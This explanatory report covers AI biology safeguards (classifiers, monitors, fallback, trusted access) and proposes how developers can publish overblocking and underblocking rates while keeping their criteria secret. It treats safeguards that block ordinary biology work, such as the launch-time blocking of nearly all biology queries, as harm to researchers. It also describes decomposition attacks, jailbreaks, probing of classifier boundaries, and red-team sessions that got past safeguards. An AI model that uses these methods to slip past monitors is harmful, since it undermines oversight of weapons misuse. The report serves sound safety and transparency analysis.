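# Publishing the error rates of AI biology safeguards while keeping their criteria confidential

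## How biology safeguards work and why their criteria are kept secret

A biology safeguard is a set of measures that an AI developer puts around a language model to keep people from using it to make a biological weapon. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use such safeguards but describe them publicly only in outline. They keep the detailed criteria for which biology content to block confidential. No set of criteria sorts every question correctly. A safeguard can block a harmless question (overblocking) or let through one it should have blocked (underblocking), and people who cannot read the criteria have no simple way to find out how often either happens. A developer could publish these error rates while keeping the criteria confidential.

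Developers adopted these measures as a precaution. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the protections meant for a model that could, as it explained in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model. Fourteen months later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it conceded that nobody can be fully confident about how capable a model is.

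Much of the same knowledge is also used to make medicines. People in the field call such knowledge dual-use, and most of the hard decisions concern it. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to produce a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about an update to its filters, gives both examples.

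### One question, several layers

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, asks whether it is safe to answer the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine designer needs the answer, but someone hoping to alter a virus to evade the immune system might need it too. Suppose a user types the question into ChatGPT agent.

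The first safeguard is refusal training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, so it should decline or reply in general terms. This training changes how the model behaves but doesn't remove what it knows, so a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the training, can still bring out that knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, lists this among the method's limits.

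OpenAI therefore monitors all of the agent's traffic with two automated checks. A fast topic classifier checks only whether a text is about biology. A request for help with a spreadsheet needs no further check, but the question about viral proteins goes on to the reasoning monitor. This slower model determines which category of OpenAI's biological threat taxonomy a response falls into, if any, and so whether the user may see it. It would presumably allow a textbook account of how antibodies bind to a virus, but it should block a reply that drifted into laboratory instructions for changing the virus.

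Splitting the work this way probably saves time and computing power, since the slow reasoning monitor reads only text that the fast classifier recognises as biology. It also means the monitor never reads any biology the classifier misses. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold, the score above which it passes a text on, to catch at least 95% of biology-related content in testing. The missed text might barely touch on biology, or somebody might have disguised it, which would be far more worrying. The system partly guards against this by scanning user messages, calls to outside tools and the model's final output, so the classifier can still catch an answer after missing the question.

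When a check is triggered, ChatGPT agent withholds the response. Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic offers to the general public, uses a milder measure called fallback, which sends a flagged query to a less capable model, in this case Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also relies on classifiers, and its post describes how it makes them. Staff write a "constitution" of rules that separate permitted content from content to block. They ask experts inside and outside the company to comment, produce training examples from the rules, retrain the classifier on those examples, and check that it still flags harmful and dual-use research content.

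The criteria therefore exist in two forms, the written text and what the classifier learned from the examples. The boundary between allowed and blocked content may differ slightly between the two. The Frontier Model Forum lists a classifier's misinterpretation of its constitution among the known weaknesses of the approach. When a biologist's request is blocked, it is the classifier's boundary that applies, and this may not be the one the rule writers intended.

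The last layer deals with accounts. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of attempts to create a biological threat, passes suspicious cases to expert human reviewers, bans users, and in extreme cases may notify the police. A single odd question about surface proteins is unlikely to draw attention at this stage, but a month of such questions might.

Trusted access programmes give vetted users looser safeguards, because the wording of a request often isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Wybitul argues that the danger depends on who is asking and why, and that users may invent what they type about themselves, so developers should rely on evidence from outside the chat, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a biosafety certificate. For its biology programme, OpenAI requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and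 a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has the full safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations. A virologist with access and a student without it can send identical questions and get different treatment, and both decisions can be correct under the developer's rules. An error rate therefore means little unless the developer says which group of users it covers.

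### What developers publish and what they hold back

OpenAI has published the names and short definitions of the three most important parts of its taxonomy, along with how the agent should treat each one.

| Category | What it covers | Ordinary user | Vetted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weaponization | Help tied to real weapons processes and unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as hiding an order from DNA synthesis screening | No help | No help |
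| High Risk Dual Use Biology | Meaningful help with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating agent, including for vaccines and therapies | No detailed, actionable help | Detailed help |
| Low Risk Dual Use Biology | General explanations that would not directly equip someone for laboratory or computational work | General answers | General answers |

These definitions let a scientist guess how the agent will treat an extreme case. They are much less useful for cases in the middle, where the agent's response depends almost entirely on whether help is "meaningful". The public taxonomy leaves out the specific rules that would settle, for example, how much detail about a surface protein counts as meaningful help with modifying a virus. OpenAI describes the public account as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details that it considers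 unsuitable for disclosure. Even for the topic classifier's threshold, outsiders know only the target of catching 95% of biology content, not the score at which the classifier flags content.

Anthropic's disclosure is similar. Anthropic names virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use areas in which Fable falls back to the weaker model. It has also published a diagram showing the boundary moving to let more benign content through. The diagram includes a safety margin of very likely benign content that Anthropic blocks on purpose, but it does not show which questions fall inside that margin.

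### The argument over secrecy

OpenAI says it is withholding the full report because some of it could be useful to attackers. This is easy to believe given how the company built its rules. OpenAI worked with outside experts to map how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and collected dozens of techniques. It then marked as critical the steps where failure would badly slow an attacker or make them give up. Because the rules guard those steps, someone who read them could learn which steps matter, which a novice might not know.

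A precise list would also help with evasion. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a plainly harmful request into mundane questions that a safeguard will allow one at a time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts. Anyone who had the exact criteria could write each piece to fall just within what the safeguard allows. Some potential readers are skilled. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and in September 2026 it said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

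Even when the criteria are secret, anyone can probe the boundary by sending questions and noting which ones get through. But this takes many queries, and OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to continue for weeks or months, which gives account reviewers time to notice. Reading published criteria would give reviewers no such warning. This seems to be the best argument for confidentiality. It justifies hiding details that would save an attacker a lot of probing, but it gives little reason to hide aggregate figures, such as the share of benign questions that a safeguard blocked last month.

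Secrecy mostly burdens people with legitimate work to do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate them. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions. Anthropic then rewrote its rules, which in its own tests cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic invites feedback from users, and a biologist whose question was rerouted before the rewrite could report that the safeguard had blocked something harmless. But because she couldn't see the criteria, she couldn't argue that the safeguard had misapplied them or that one of them was badly drawn.

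When a harmless question triggers a fallback, outsiders also cannot tell whether the developer meant to block questions of that kind or the classifier misfired, because the user sees the same fallback either way. What a developer intends to block can also change considerably from one model to the next. In TIME's 2025 article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic described an effort to narrowly target only the most pernicious misuses. By the launch of Fable 5, it was blocking nearly the whole subject of biology. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing that change, but if developers said nothing, one with sloppy rules would look much like one with careful rules from outside.

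Published error rates would address only some of these objections. They could show whether a safeguard blocks one benign question in fifty or one in five, and with suitable labels they could distinguish intended blocks from accidental ones. But a monthly percentage would not directly help a biologist whose question was blocked, who would need an appeal or trusted access.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

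To count mistakes, someone has to judge each query independently of the safeguard's decision. This judgement, called the reference label, marks the query as either benign or one that should be blocked. Comparing the labels with the safeguard's decisions gives four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a developer's model receives one million biology queries in a month, of which 1,000 should be blocked.

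| | Should be blocked | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 (true positives, TP) | 19,980 (false positives, FP: overblocking) | 20,930 |
| Answered | 50 (false negatives, FN: underblocking) | 979,020 (true negatives, TN) | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

"Blocked" includes refusals and fallbacks. Four rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Imaginary developer |
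|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Of all benign queries, the share that the safeguard blocks | FP / (FP + TN) | 19,980 / 999,000 = 2% |
| False discovery rate | Of all blocked queries, the benign share | FP / (FP + TP) | 19,980 / 20,930 = 95.5% |
| Precision | Of all blocked queries, the share that deserved it | TP / (TP + FP) | 950 / 20,930 = 4.5% |
| Recall | Of all queries that should be blocked, the share that the safeguard blocks | TP / (TP + FN) | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |

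Precision and the false discovery rate add up to one, and so do recall and the false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous queries that the safeguard answers. The false-positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 19,980 mistakes, but the first divides them by all benign queries and the second by all blocked queries. The imaginary developer could therefore truthfully announce that it wrongly blocks only 2% of benign biology questions, while a critic could truthfully say that more than 95% of its blocks are wrong.

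A developer can usually raise recall by lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it flags queries on weaker evidence, but this tends to reduce precision. The classifier then catches more of the 1,000 dangerous queries but also flags more benign ones. OpenAI, which has published precision and recall for its two automated checks, says that it prioritized recall and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses as a result.

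The gap between 2% and 95% comes from the base rate, the share of queries in a population that should be blocked. It is 0.1% for the imaginary developer. Real base rates may well be low too: Wybitul estimates that only 0.85% of queries to a general chatbot would meet extra friction if every question about pathogens required verification, and dangerous questions can only be a part of those. When almost everyone asking is harmless, even a small false-positive rate produces far more wrong blocks than right ones. The relation is exact:

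precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the developer tests the same safeguard on a set of questions, half of which are dangerous. If recall is still 95% and the false-positive rate is still 2%, precision is about 98%, compared with 4.5% on live traffic. To reach even 50% precision on live traffic, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to just under 0.1%, or about one in 1,050 benign questions.

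## Deciding what counts as a wrongly blocked query

The formulas for these rates are simple, but before applying them a developer has to decide whose judgement makes a query benign, which responses count as blocks, whether to count queries, sessions or people, and whose traffic to include. Each choice can change the published rate severalfold without any change to the safeguard.

Suppose a developer handles 10,000,000 sessions in a month, where a session is one continuous conversation with the model. Of these, 300,000 concern biology. A panel of independent biologists reads all 300,000 (no real panel could, but this keeps the arithmetic simple) and judges that 600 warranted blocking. The safeguard blocked 540 of those 600, along with 9,000 benign biology sessions and nothing outside biology.

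| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks as a share of all sessions | 9,540 / 10,000,000 | 0.095% |
| False-positive rate on benign biology | 9,000 / 299,400 | 3.0% |
| False discovery rate | 9,000 / 9,540 | 94.3% |
| Recall | 540 / 600 | 90% |

### Whose judgement makes a query benign

The easiest way to produce reference labels is to apply the developer's own policy. Anthropic did this to test the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1. It sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, had a language model apply Anthropic's policy to identify the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of those the new safeguards would block. A developer can label thousands of sessions this way without showing anyone its rules.

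But labels of this kind only show where the classifier departs from the rules, not whether the rules are good. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5, so nearly every block was correct under the company's own policy, including blocks on homework questions. If the policy had covered all of biology, no biology query would have counted as benign, and nobody could have calculated a false-positive rate, because the number of benign queries is its denominator.

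Independent experts can find bad rules, but someone has to tell them whether to judge if the person asking is harmless or if the answer is safe to give to a stranger. Wybitul argues that the danger of a dual-use query depends on the sender, but a reviewer who has only the transcript can't judge the sender. The question about strangers therefore seems better, and the invented panel answered that one. Its 600 sessions shouldn't be read as 600 would-be attackers, since many could come from honest vaccine researchers whose questions a safeguard should still block when it doesn't know who is asking.

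Experts also disagree about which blocks are wrong. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that technological development is inherently dual-use and calls Anthropic's case for regulating AI on those grounds superficial. A reviewer who shares that view would presumably mark many of Anthropic's intended blocks as mistakes, while a biosecurity specialist might mark far fewer. Other cases are easier to judge. The same biologist complains that Fable 5's original safeguards would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and Anthropic's August update allowed much the same kinds of questions.

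A developer can at least show how much the disagreement matters by publishing two false-positive rates, which is more honest than settling the disputed cases without saying so. If the hypothetical panel split over 2,000 of the 9,000 blocked sessions, the rate would be 3.0% with the disputed sessions counted as benign and about 2.4% with them counted as correct blocks.

The remaining option is a taxonomy published by someone outside the company, such as BioTIER's three tiers. Everyone can read it, and several developers can score themselves against it, but it probably lacks detail. Wybitul notes that existing frameworks, such as laboratory biosafety levels, typically classify high-level things like whole organisms or compounds. To label questions, experts would have to break each entry into pieces of knowledge, such as how to procure, grow and purify a pathogen, and then judge how often each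 piece serves a harmless purpose.

Two reasonable taxonomies can also give opposite labels to the same decision. In Wybitul's illustrative scheme, knowledge of viral surface proteins is high risk and requires a biosafety certificate. Under OpenAI's published categories, a general explanation of which features antibodies recognise would probably be low risk. Allowing an unverified user to receive this explanation would therefore be correct under OpenAI's categories but count as underblocking under Wybitul's scheme.

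If a developer can afford two sets of labels, it should probably base one on its own policy and get the other from an independent panel. The policy labels show whether the classifier follows the rules, while the panel's labels are a check on the rules themselves. A safeguard can score well against one set and badly against the other, most obviously when the developer overblocks on purpose.

### The safety margin

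Anthropic's diagram of its biology classifiers arranges content from left to right: clearly benign (dark green), very likely benign (light green), dual-use (orange) and clearly harmful (red). The system blocks everything to the right of the classifier boundary. The light green band is the safety margin.

Anthropic has used "false positive" in ways that give different answers to whether a block in the light green band is an error. Early in the August post, false positives are cases where the classifier fires on out-of-scope content, meaning content the company doesn't consider potentially harmful. By the end, they are very low-risk requests inside the safety margin that still trigger the classifier. The Fable 5.1 system card, in a passage on cybersecurity rather than biology, defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Taken literally, this excludes the margin, because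 Anthropic blocks the margin on purpose. Anthropic's announcement of the same model, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes false positives as cases where the system flags benign content, which includes the margin.

These passing explanations do little harm in prose, but they would do a lot of harm as the definitions behind a percentage. Suppose that 7,000 of the 9,000 benign sessions lie in a margin that the hypothetical developer always blocks, and that its policy otherwise agrees with the panel. The safeguard should then have blocked 7,600 sessions according to the policy, but only 600 according to the panel.

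| | Panel's labels | Developer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the safeguard should block | 600 | 7,600 |
| Benign sessions | 299,400 | 292,400 |
| Wrongly blocked sessions | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| False-positive rate | 3.0% | 0.68% |
| False discovery rate | 94.3% | 21.0% |
| Recall | 90% | 99.2% |

The safeguard looks very good in the policy column and rather clumsy in the panel column, though both describe the same 9,540 blocks. The change in recall is perhaps more worrying than the change in the false-positive rate. The safeguard missed the same 60 sessions in both columns, but that is 60 out of 7,600 in the policy column and 60 out of 600 in the panel column. The policy column's total includes 7,000 blocked sessions that were almost certainly harmless, and counting them as correct blocks makes the safeguard look better at catching dangerous sessions than it is. A developer should therefore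 calculate recall without the margin, even if it scores everything else against its own policy.

The policy rate can also fall without helping anyone. If the developer redefined the margin to include another 1,000 of the benign sessions it was already blocking, the rate would drop from 0.68% to 0.34%, but the developer would still be blocking the same sessions.

Policy changes cause a similar problem when a developer compares error rates from two dates. Anthropic announced that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, and it attributed part of the drop to now letting users ask Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities. Under the system card's definition, the earlier blocks on this work were intended, so they weren't false positives until the policy changed. The 60% drop therefore reflects both the more permissive policy and any improvement in the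 classifier's accuracy, and only Anthropic can separate the two.

A margin can still be justified. Classifiers make mistakes, and people disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a boundary drawn exactly where the harm begins would let some of those tasks through. It makes sense to count margin blocks as overblocking but report them separately from misfires, because the remedies differ. The hypothetical developer could reduce its 2,000 misfires by retraining the classifier. To reduce the 7,000 margin blocks, it would have to accept more risk or build a classifier good enough to need a smaller margin. Publishing the 7,000 figure doesn't reveal which questions are in the margin.

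### Refusals, fallbacks and vague answers

A developer also has to say which events it counts as blocks. Refusals are the obvious case, but they can come from the model's own training or from a classifier around it, and a test may cover only one of these. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. It ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so a biologist could encounter constant fallbacks even if the model has an excellent over-refusal score.

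Fallbacks are easy to count because the system can log each switch to another model. It is harder to measure how much worse the resulting answers are. A student who asks how vaccines work will probably get a good answer from the weaker model, but someone designing a protein may get a useless one. One way to measure the loss is to run the same tasks with and without the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The difference is small, but a large loss on a few tasks can have little effect on the average over a whole benchmark.

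Fallback counts also need care because they combine correct and wrong blocks. Anthropic's cut of about 85% in biology fallbacks, for example, was a fall in all blocks. In the invented example, an 85% cut would remove 8,109 of the 9,540 blocks. Only 540 of the original blocks were correct, so at least 7,569 of those removed must have been wrong. A large fall in fallbacks is therefore decent evidence of less overblocking wherever most blocks are wrong. It is almost no evidence about recall, because the total could fall by 85% even if the safeguard stopped catching any dangerous sessions. Anthropic's separate check on harmful content matters for this reason.

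Vague answers are the hardest cases to count. When a model has learned to reply only in general terms, its answers leave no entry in a classifier's log, so someone has to read them and judge whether the model withheld information. Searching for refusal phrases won't work either. In an Anthropic test about illegal substances, the model declined to name an injection dose and then gave specific details about making an injection safer. A program that looks for apologies would have recorded a refusal, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading treats this pattern as a possible failure to refuse.

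Other responses fall between an answer and a block. Wybitul suggests that a system could ask the user to verify their identity, or hold a borderline answer for an extra safety review. A researcher who completes the check in two minutes loses very little, but one who can't obtain the required certificate is effectively refused. If a safeguard ends the whole chat, the log shows one block, even though the user may have had ten more questions.

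The simplest solution is to publish a count for each type of event and say which types are included in the headline rate. Refusals and fallbacks belong in it. Vague answers probably belong in a separate estimate, because identifying them depends on a reader's judgement and including them would make the headline rate less reliable.

### Queries, sessions, users and tasks

The same blocks produce different rates depending on what the developer counts. If a safeguard wrongly blocks each benign query with probability *p*, and the blocks are independent of one another, then the chance that a session of *n* queries meets at least one block is

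1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each query has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, a session of 20 queries has an 18% chance of including at least one wrongful block. The real figure is probably lower, because a conversation tends to stay on one subject and its blocks cluster together. Still, a developer could correctly report an error rate of 1% while a user is wrongly blocked in something closer to one session in six.

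Counting users makes the burden even more visible. If a professional biologist has ten sessions in a month and each has a 30% chance of a block, the biologist has a 97% chance of being blocked at least once. However, a frustrated user who rewords a blocked question 15 times adds 15 blocks to a count of queries but only one to a count of sessions or users.

Whether errors are counted by query or by task also affects the measured rate of underblocking. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known software exploits. In ten sessions its testers used decomposition attacks, splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, such as explaining a type of vulnerability or writing a small utility. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, each time with help from a second,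 less capable model. The safeguard made no mistakes in those sessions if errors are counted by query, but it arguably made four if they are counted by task. Even the count by task is open to dispute, because Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided.

Sessions are probably the best main unit for measuring overblocking, because each corresponds roughly to one piece of work and retries don't inflate the count. A developer should also report the share of users who were wrongly blocked at least once, because a 3% rate could mean a small nuisance for everyone or a useless product for a few. To measure underblocking, the developer needs to judge whole sessions or, where it can link sessions, whole tasks, because single queries are too small a unit.

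### Whose traffic goes into the count

The invented developer's block rate of 0.095% looks negligible because it is calculated over all sessions, 97% of which have nothing to do with biology and were never at risk from a biology safeguard. If pathogen questions make up only 0.85% of queries, as Wybitul estimates, a developer could refuse every one of them and still advertise that more than 99% of queries went through, even though the model would be useless to virologists.

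Biology traffic is a better population, but someone has to decide which sessions belong to it. If the developer uses an automatic topic classifier, the sessions it misses are left out of the calculation. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of biology sessions, including 30 of the 60 dangerous ones that the safeguard failed to block. Measured recall then rises from 90% to 94.7%, because the developer never looks at those 30. The developer should therefore check a sample of the traffic that the classifier labelled as something else.

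Even an accurate rate for biology averages over very different people. Suppose 20,000 of the benign biology sessions come from professionals, and the safeguard blocks 6,000 of those sessions.

| Population | Benign sessions | Blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benign biology | 299,400 | 9,000 | 3.0% |
| Professional biologists | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 279,400 | 3,000 | 1.1% |

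Professionals account for less than 7% of the benign sessions but two-thirds of the wrong blocks. The 30% may understate their difficulties, because it leaves out the dual-use questions that the panel agreed the safeguard should block for strangers. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Trusted access removes some of these people from the general population. When Anthropic vetted users by hand for exemption from an earlier set of classifiers, it looked at their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. It has since set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it had recently expanded when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the rare disease research projects that Anthropic funds through grants may also qualify for exemptions.

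If all 20,000 professional sessions moved to such a programme, the false-positive rate for general users would fall from 3.0% to 1.1%, even though their safeguard hadn't changed. The scientists would be better off if their new safeguards blocked less. But the published rate would fall by the same amount if they went to a competitor, or stopped asking about biology because they expected a block. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know how many sessions moved into the programme and how often its safeguards block benign work. Vetted users can still be wrongly blocked because they still face safeguards, which Anthropic describes as "more permissive" in its own verification programme.

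A programme will also exclude some professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions with service agreements, even though OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Wybitul warns that certificates unavailable in some countries could shut out legitimate scientists there. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 professional sessions move to the programme and 5,000 stay, with the same 30% rate in both groups. The general rate falls to 1.6%, but scientists outside the programme still lose 30% of their benign sessions, and those sessions now count for less in the average.

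The share of professional sessions can also rise. Anthropic offers a team plan to scientists who run a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution, and they can add their researchers to it. If an offer like this doubled the invented developer's professional sessions without loosening any safeguards, the false-positive rate would rise from 3.0% to 4.7%. The developer would look worse because it had attracted more of the people it hoped to help. Publishing separate rates for professionals and for everyone else would avoid this confusion, provided that the developer can recognise professionals, for example through verified accounts.

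### The minimum definition

Readers of a published error rate should be able to tell what was counted and what that count was divided by. The hypothetical developer could provide this information in a short table without revealing any of its rules about biology content.

| Item | What to state | The invented developer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Its name, with both counts | False-positive rate: 9,000 / 299,400 = 3.0% |
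| Reference label | Who judged the sessions, and what they were asked | Independent biologists: "Is this answer safe to give to a stranger?" |
| Safety margin | Whether it counts as error, and its size | Counted as error; 7,000 of the 9,000 |
| Event | Which responses count as blocks | Refusals and fallbacks, but not vague answers |
| Unit | Query, session, user or task | Sessions with at least one block |
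| Population | Whose traffic, how the developer selected it, and who is missing | Benign biology sessions; users with trusted access counted separately |
| Version and dates | Model, safeguard and policy version, and the period covered | One named version of each, over one calendar month |

If any entry changes between months, the developer should recalculate the older figure under the new definition before claiming an improvement. If it can't, for example because it has deleted the old sessions, it should start a new series instead of extending the old one.

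## What developers have published so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published error figures for their safeguards, but none of the disclosures gives both error rates for ordinary biology questions. OpenAI used deliberately hard test cases, Anthropic's fullest results are for chemistry, and Anthropic's 2026 announcements about Fable mostly give percentage changes without the starting figures. Outsiders can calculate some of the missing numbers, but usually only by assuming something the developer could have stated.

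### Anthropic's classifier experiments

Anthropic published its first detailed error rates in January 2025, well before it released Fable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described two classifiers trained from a written constitution. One reads what the user types, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

The researchers tested two versions of this system, and their results are easily confused. They built the first to be as hard to break as possible. They invited 405 people to try to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But this version refused far more requests than later ones.

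The much lower overblocking figure comes from the second version, whose constitution covered chemical weapons. This version increased refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Against automated attacks that the researchers had kept out of training, the guarded model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Quoting the 3,000 hours alongside the 0.38-point increase therefore combines one system's robustness result with another's overblocking rate. The 95% figure belongs with the 0.38-point increase, although it measures performance against computer-generated attacks, not against determined people.

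The human test also revealed underblocking that would not show up in a classifier's own scores. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The researchers then discovered that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) after the flag. To measure how much dangerous material reaches users, a developer has to check what they received as well as what the classifier flagged.

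The 0.38% figure counts extra refusals across all traffic, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which requests were benign. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, most of the extra refusals were probably mistakes, but they may have affected only a small group of users. If the invented developer's safeguard added refusals at the same rate, it would refuse an extra 38,000 of its 10,000,000 monthly sessions. If all of those were about biology, they would make up almost 13% of biology sessions.

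Sharma and colleagues also reported results by difficulty. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It was 26.05%, about 17 times as high, on chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder collection written at graduate level. These questions are easy to label as harmless because they are public and were written to test knowledge, though some of the difference may reflect advanced chemistry that is close to weapons work. Still, a chemist who saw only the 0.38% figure would have had little reason to expect the safeguard to flag about one in four graduate-level questions.

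The researchers printed full versions of their constitutions in an appendix but left out some details of the method for security reasons. The permitted categories include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic published both rules and error rates for this research system, but it has been more guarded about the biology rules in its products.

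Anthropic followed with a successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026 and reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.38%. This looks like real progress, but the figure is again an average over all users' traffic. The drop could mean that the graduate-level chemist is now rarely refused, or that the classifiers no longer block people whose questions only came close to the subject.

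### OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's safety document for ChatGPT agent gives scores for the system's two automated checks. It is one of the few biology disclosures to cover both false positives and false negatives.

| Check | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Text about biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Text in a restricted category of the threat taxonomy | 0.838 | 0.647 |

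The two rows aren't directly comparable, because a mistake has different consequences in each. If the topic classifier wrongly flags a recipe as biology, the recipe goes to the reasoning monitor, which will probably allow it, and the user may never notice. But the user loses the answer if the monitor wrongly flags a textbook explanation. The monitor's precision is therefore a much closer measure of what this reference calls overblocking.

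Precision of 0.647 means a false discovery rate of about 35% in the test. A biologist would probably rather know the false-positive rate, but OpenAI's two scores aren't enough to calculate it. The missing piece is the mix of the test set. If *R* is recall, *P* is precision and *h* is the harmful share of the test cases, then

false-positive rate = *R* × (1 − *P*) / *P* × *h* / (1 − *h*)

An example with 1,000 test cases shows the effect of *h*. If 500 are harmful, the monitor catches 419 of them. Those 419 make up 64.7% of its flags, so it raises about 648 flags in total and wrongly flags about 229 of the 500 benign cases, or 46%. If only 200 cases are harmful, the monitor catches about 168 and wrongly flags about 91 of the 800 benign cases, or 11%.

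| Share of test cases that belong to the target category | Topic classifier's false-positive rate | Reasoning monitor's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 34% | 46% |
| One fifth | 8.6% | 11% |
| One twentieth | 1.8% | 2.4% |

All three rows are consistent with the scores that OpenAI published. The monitor's scores rule out only mixes in which more than about 69% of the cases were harmful, since the false-positive rate would then have to exceed 100%. If OpenAI also published how many test cases were harmful and how many were benign, readers could calculate the false-positive rate without learning anything about the content of the cases.

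Even then, the answer would describe the monitor's performance on the test, not in ordinary use. OpenAI chose hard cases, presumably including many benign ones that resemble dangerous ones, so the monitor's false-positive rate on everyday biology is probably lower. Its precision on live traffic could still be much worse, because dangerous sessions are rarer there. A monitor with OpenAI's recall and an 11% false-positive rate would correctly block about 503 of the invented developer's 300,000 biology sessions and wrongly block about 33,000, for a precision of roughly 1.5%. The 0.647 figure therefore does not show that two-thirds of blocked users deserved to be blocked.

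Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI adjusted a result to account for a hard test. It estimated that the prompts in its gender-stereotype test were about ten times as challenging as normal traffic, so it divided the measured bias by ten before reporting it. The factor is crude, but readers can see it and dispute it. A similar estimate for the biology monitor would be useful, ideally based on a random sample of real questions.

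The monitor sees only what the topic classifier sends it, so multiplying their recall scores (0.960 × 0.838) gives an estimate that the pair would catch about 80% of harmful text. This assumes that the topic classifier misses harmful biology as often as it misses biology in general, and that its misses are unrelated to the monitor's. Plainly worded weapons questions should be easy to recognise as biology, which would make the true figure higher, but an attacker who disguises a question might fool both checks at once. The estimate also leaves out the model's own refusals and OpenAI's reviews of accounts. A test of the whole system would be more informative.

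OpenAI presumably took the reference labels from its own taxonomy, which the monitor also applies, and some of those labels may be wrong. In a separate test of whether the agent asks permission before acting, OpenAI measured a recall of 91.0% but warned that this was an underestimate, because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. If a biology test had the same problem, the monitor could be better than its measured 0.838.

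These scores stand out because most safety tests measure only one kind of error. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on eleven categories of disallowed content, such as extremism and self-harm, and reported how often the model avoided unsafe output. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on that measure. A monitor's precision, at least, drops when it flags harmless text.

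### The Fable 5 launch

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It acknowledged in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

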